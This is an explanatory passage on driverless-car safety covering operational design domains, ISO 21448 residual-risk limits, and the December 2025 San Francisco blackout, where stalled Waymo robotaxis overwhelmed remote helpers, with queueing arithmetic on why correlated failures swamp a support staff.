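Conditions such as heavy rain are often easier to recognise than the strange inputs they produce, so developers can list the conditions in which a system is designed to work. Engineers call these conditions the system's operational design domain. For a driverless car, they may include the area, road types, speeds, weather and times of day.

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles approves the domain. According to a letter from the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2025), Waymo applied in December 2022 to carry passengers throughout its approved domain, which then covered San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County. The commission approved the application in August 2023.

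Restricting the domain is like applying Chow's rule to a whole category of situations. Waymo did this when it suspended freeway trips, and again when it tightened its weather limits after a car entered a flooded road. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) says the tighter limits included keeping cars away from areas prone to flash floods. The restriction works even if the model is overconfident, because it doesn't use the model's confidence. But passengers lose many trips that would have gone well, and the car still has to detect weather changes during a journey. The restriction also excludes only the dangers that somebody thought of.

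ISO 21448, an international safety standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It uses the term "functional insufficiency", which NHTSA's administrator later applied to cars that could not cope with emergency scenes. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can address a known hazardous situation by improving the system or excluding the situation from its operating domain. They have to search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and varied test driving, and can then address those they find in the same way.

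Nobody can prove that the search is complete, and the standard doesn't require such proof. Developers instead set a limit for the residual risk, the risk that remains after all their improvements, and collect evidence that the system's risk is below it. If the limit were one hazardous event per million miles, they would need about three million miles without one, by the rule of three. They also have to keep looking for new hazards after the vehicles go into service.

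This is a sensible way to handle a long tail, since it replaces an impossible demand with one that developers can meet. How well it works depends on how they express the limit. A limit per mile counts a thousand failures on a thousand different days the same as a thousand cars failing on one evening, even though the second would disrupt a city much more.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes they also request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, a precaution that dates from early deployment, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The car waits for the worker's answer, though the worker doesn't drive it.

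Waymo (2026) gave California regulators a fuller account in a filing in January.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12 pm | Cars detect dark signals and have no notable trouble with them |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its passenger service |

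Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without outside help. The Voice of San Francisco explains that some cars stopped more than once, so accounts of the outage that mention more than 1,500 stalled cars are giving the number of stops. Waymo notes that not all the stops happened at dark signals, and that the car later continued by itself in over 96% of the stops. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

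The stops still did harm. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The hotline meant to help emergency services when a car got stuck was overloaded, as the remote confirmations were. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one 911 dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes.

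Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That fits Waymo's account that the cars behaved as designed, but the designers had chosen to make them wait where they were. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that a car that can't get help should keep moving safely or reach a safe place to stop, and that a car that pauses in a traffic lane shouldn't count as fully able to drive itself. Several companies told Senator Edward J. Markey's office, for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, that their cars are often designed to pull over if they can't reach remote staff in time, but some of Waymo's cars stayed at the junctions during the outage.

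### Why a shared problem overwhelms the helpers

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each has a 1% chance of needing help in any given minute. A remote worker takes one minute to answer a request. If the cars run into trouble independently, about ten need help in a typical minute, with a standard deviation of about three. Twenty workers are enough in all but about 0.15% of minutes, when a few cars wait an extra minute.

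Now suppose the cars need help just as often on average, but all at the same time. For 99 minutes out of 100 no car needs help, and in the other minute all 1,000 do. The average is still ten requests a minute, but the 20 workers need 50 minutes to answer them all. Twice as many workers would still need 25 minutes.

The same arithmetic applies to several readings from a camera with a dirty lens. Independent problems partly cancel out across a large group, so a large fleet needs fewer spare workers per car than a small one. A larger fleet loses this advantage when the cars share a problem, such as dark junctions, because it also has more cars arriving at those junctions.

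Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February, two months after the outage, about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. One worker for every 43 cars may be plenty on an ordinary day. If the 829 cars in the blackout area had each sent one request at once, each of those 70 people would have had about 12 requests to answer, while also helping cars in other cities.

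The requests built up over several hours, which made the problem harder to anticipate. In an invented example, workers can answer 20 requests a minute. If 19 arrive each minute, the queue stays manageable. If 30 arrive, it grows by ten a minute, and after 55 minutes 550 cars are waiting, the newest of which will wait more than 27 minutes. A fleet can therefore cope for five hours and then fail within one. Stopped cars also block other cars, which then need help too. Smith describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and speculates that in Waymo's case a poor system for sorting requests could make delays grow beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

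The simple form of Chow's rule doesn't account for this, because it assigns a fixed penalty to declining. That penalty may well be 0.3 on the scale used for pattern B when one car waits at a junction, but when hundreds wait, each one also adds to the traffic jam. If that raised the penalty to 0.6, the system should answer in pattern B, even though it would be wrong 40% of the time. The best choice for each car therefore depends on how many others are declining, which no single car can see.

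Human helpers make mistakes too. According to Senator Markey's office, a National Transportation Safety Board investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. All seven companies the office questioned refused to say how often their remote staff intervene. Without that figure, outsiders can't calculate how large a surge in requests for help the staff could handle.

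Smith calls the conditions in the outage unusual but foreseeable. Before it happened, he and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had called for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed remote staff. KQED reports that a California law, passed in 2024 before the outage, requires operators to let emergency workers reach a person on their hotlines within 30 seconds, starting in July 2026.

Waymo's fix mostly reduces the number of requests that cars send to remote staff. The company now gets an alert when requests about dark signals spike, and can mark an area as blacked out. Cars there don't need to contact remote staff, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The extent of the outage had been a hidden cause for each car, and Waymo has made it an input. This seems better than hiring enough staff for the worst evening of the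 year, but it also removes a human check at every dark junction in the area. Whether that is safe depends on how often staff used to tell a car not to go, which is hard to judge because the companies don't disclose information about interventions.

The new warning also covers only blackouts. Some Waymo cars sat in traffic during the Fourth of July crowds until their batteries ran out, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026).
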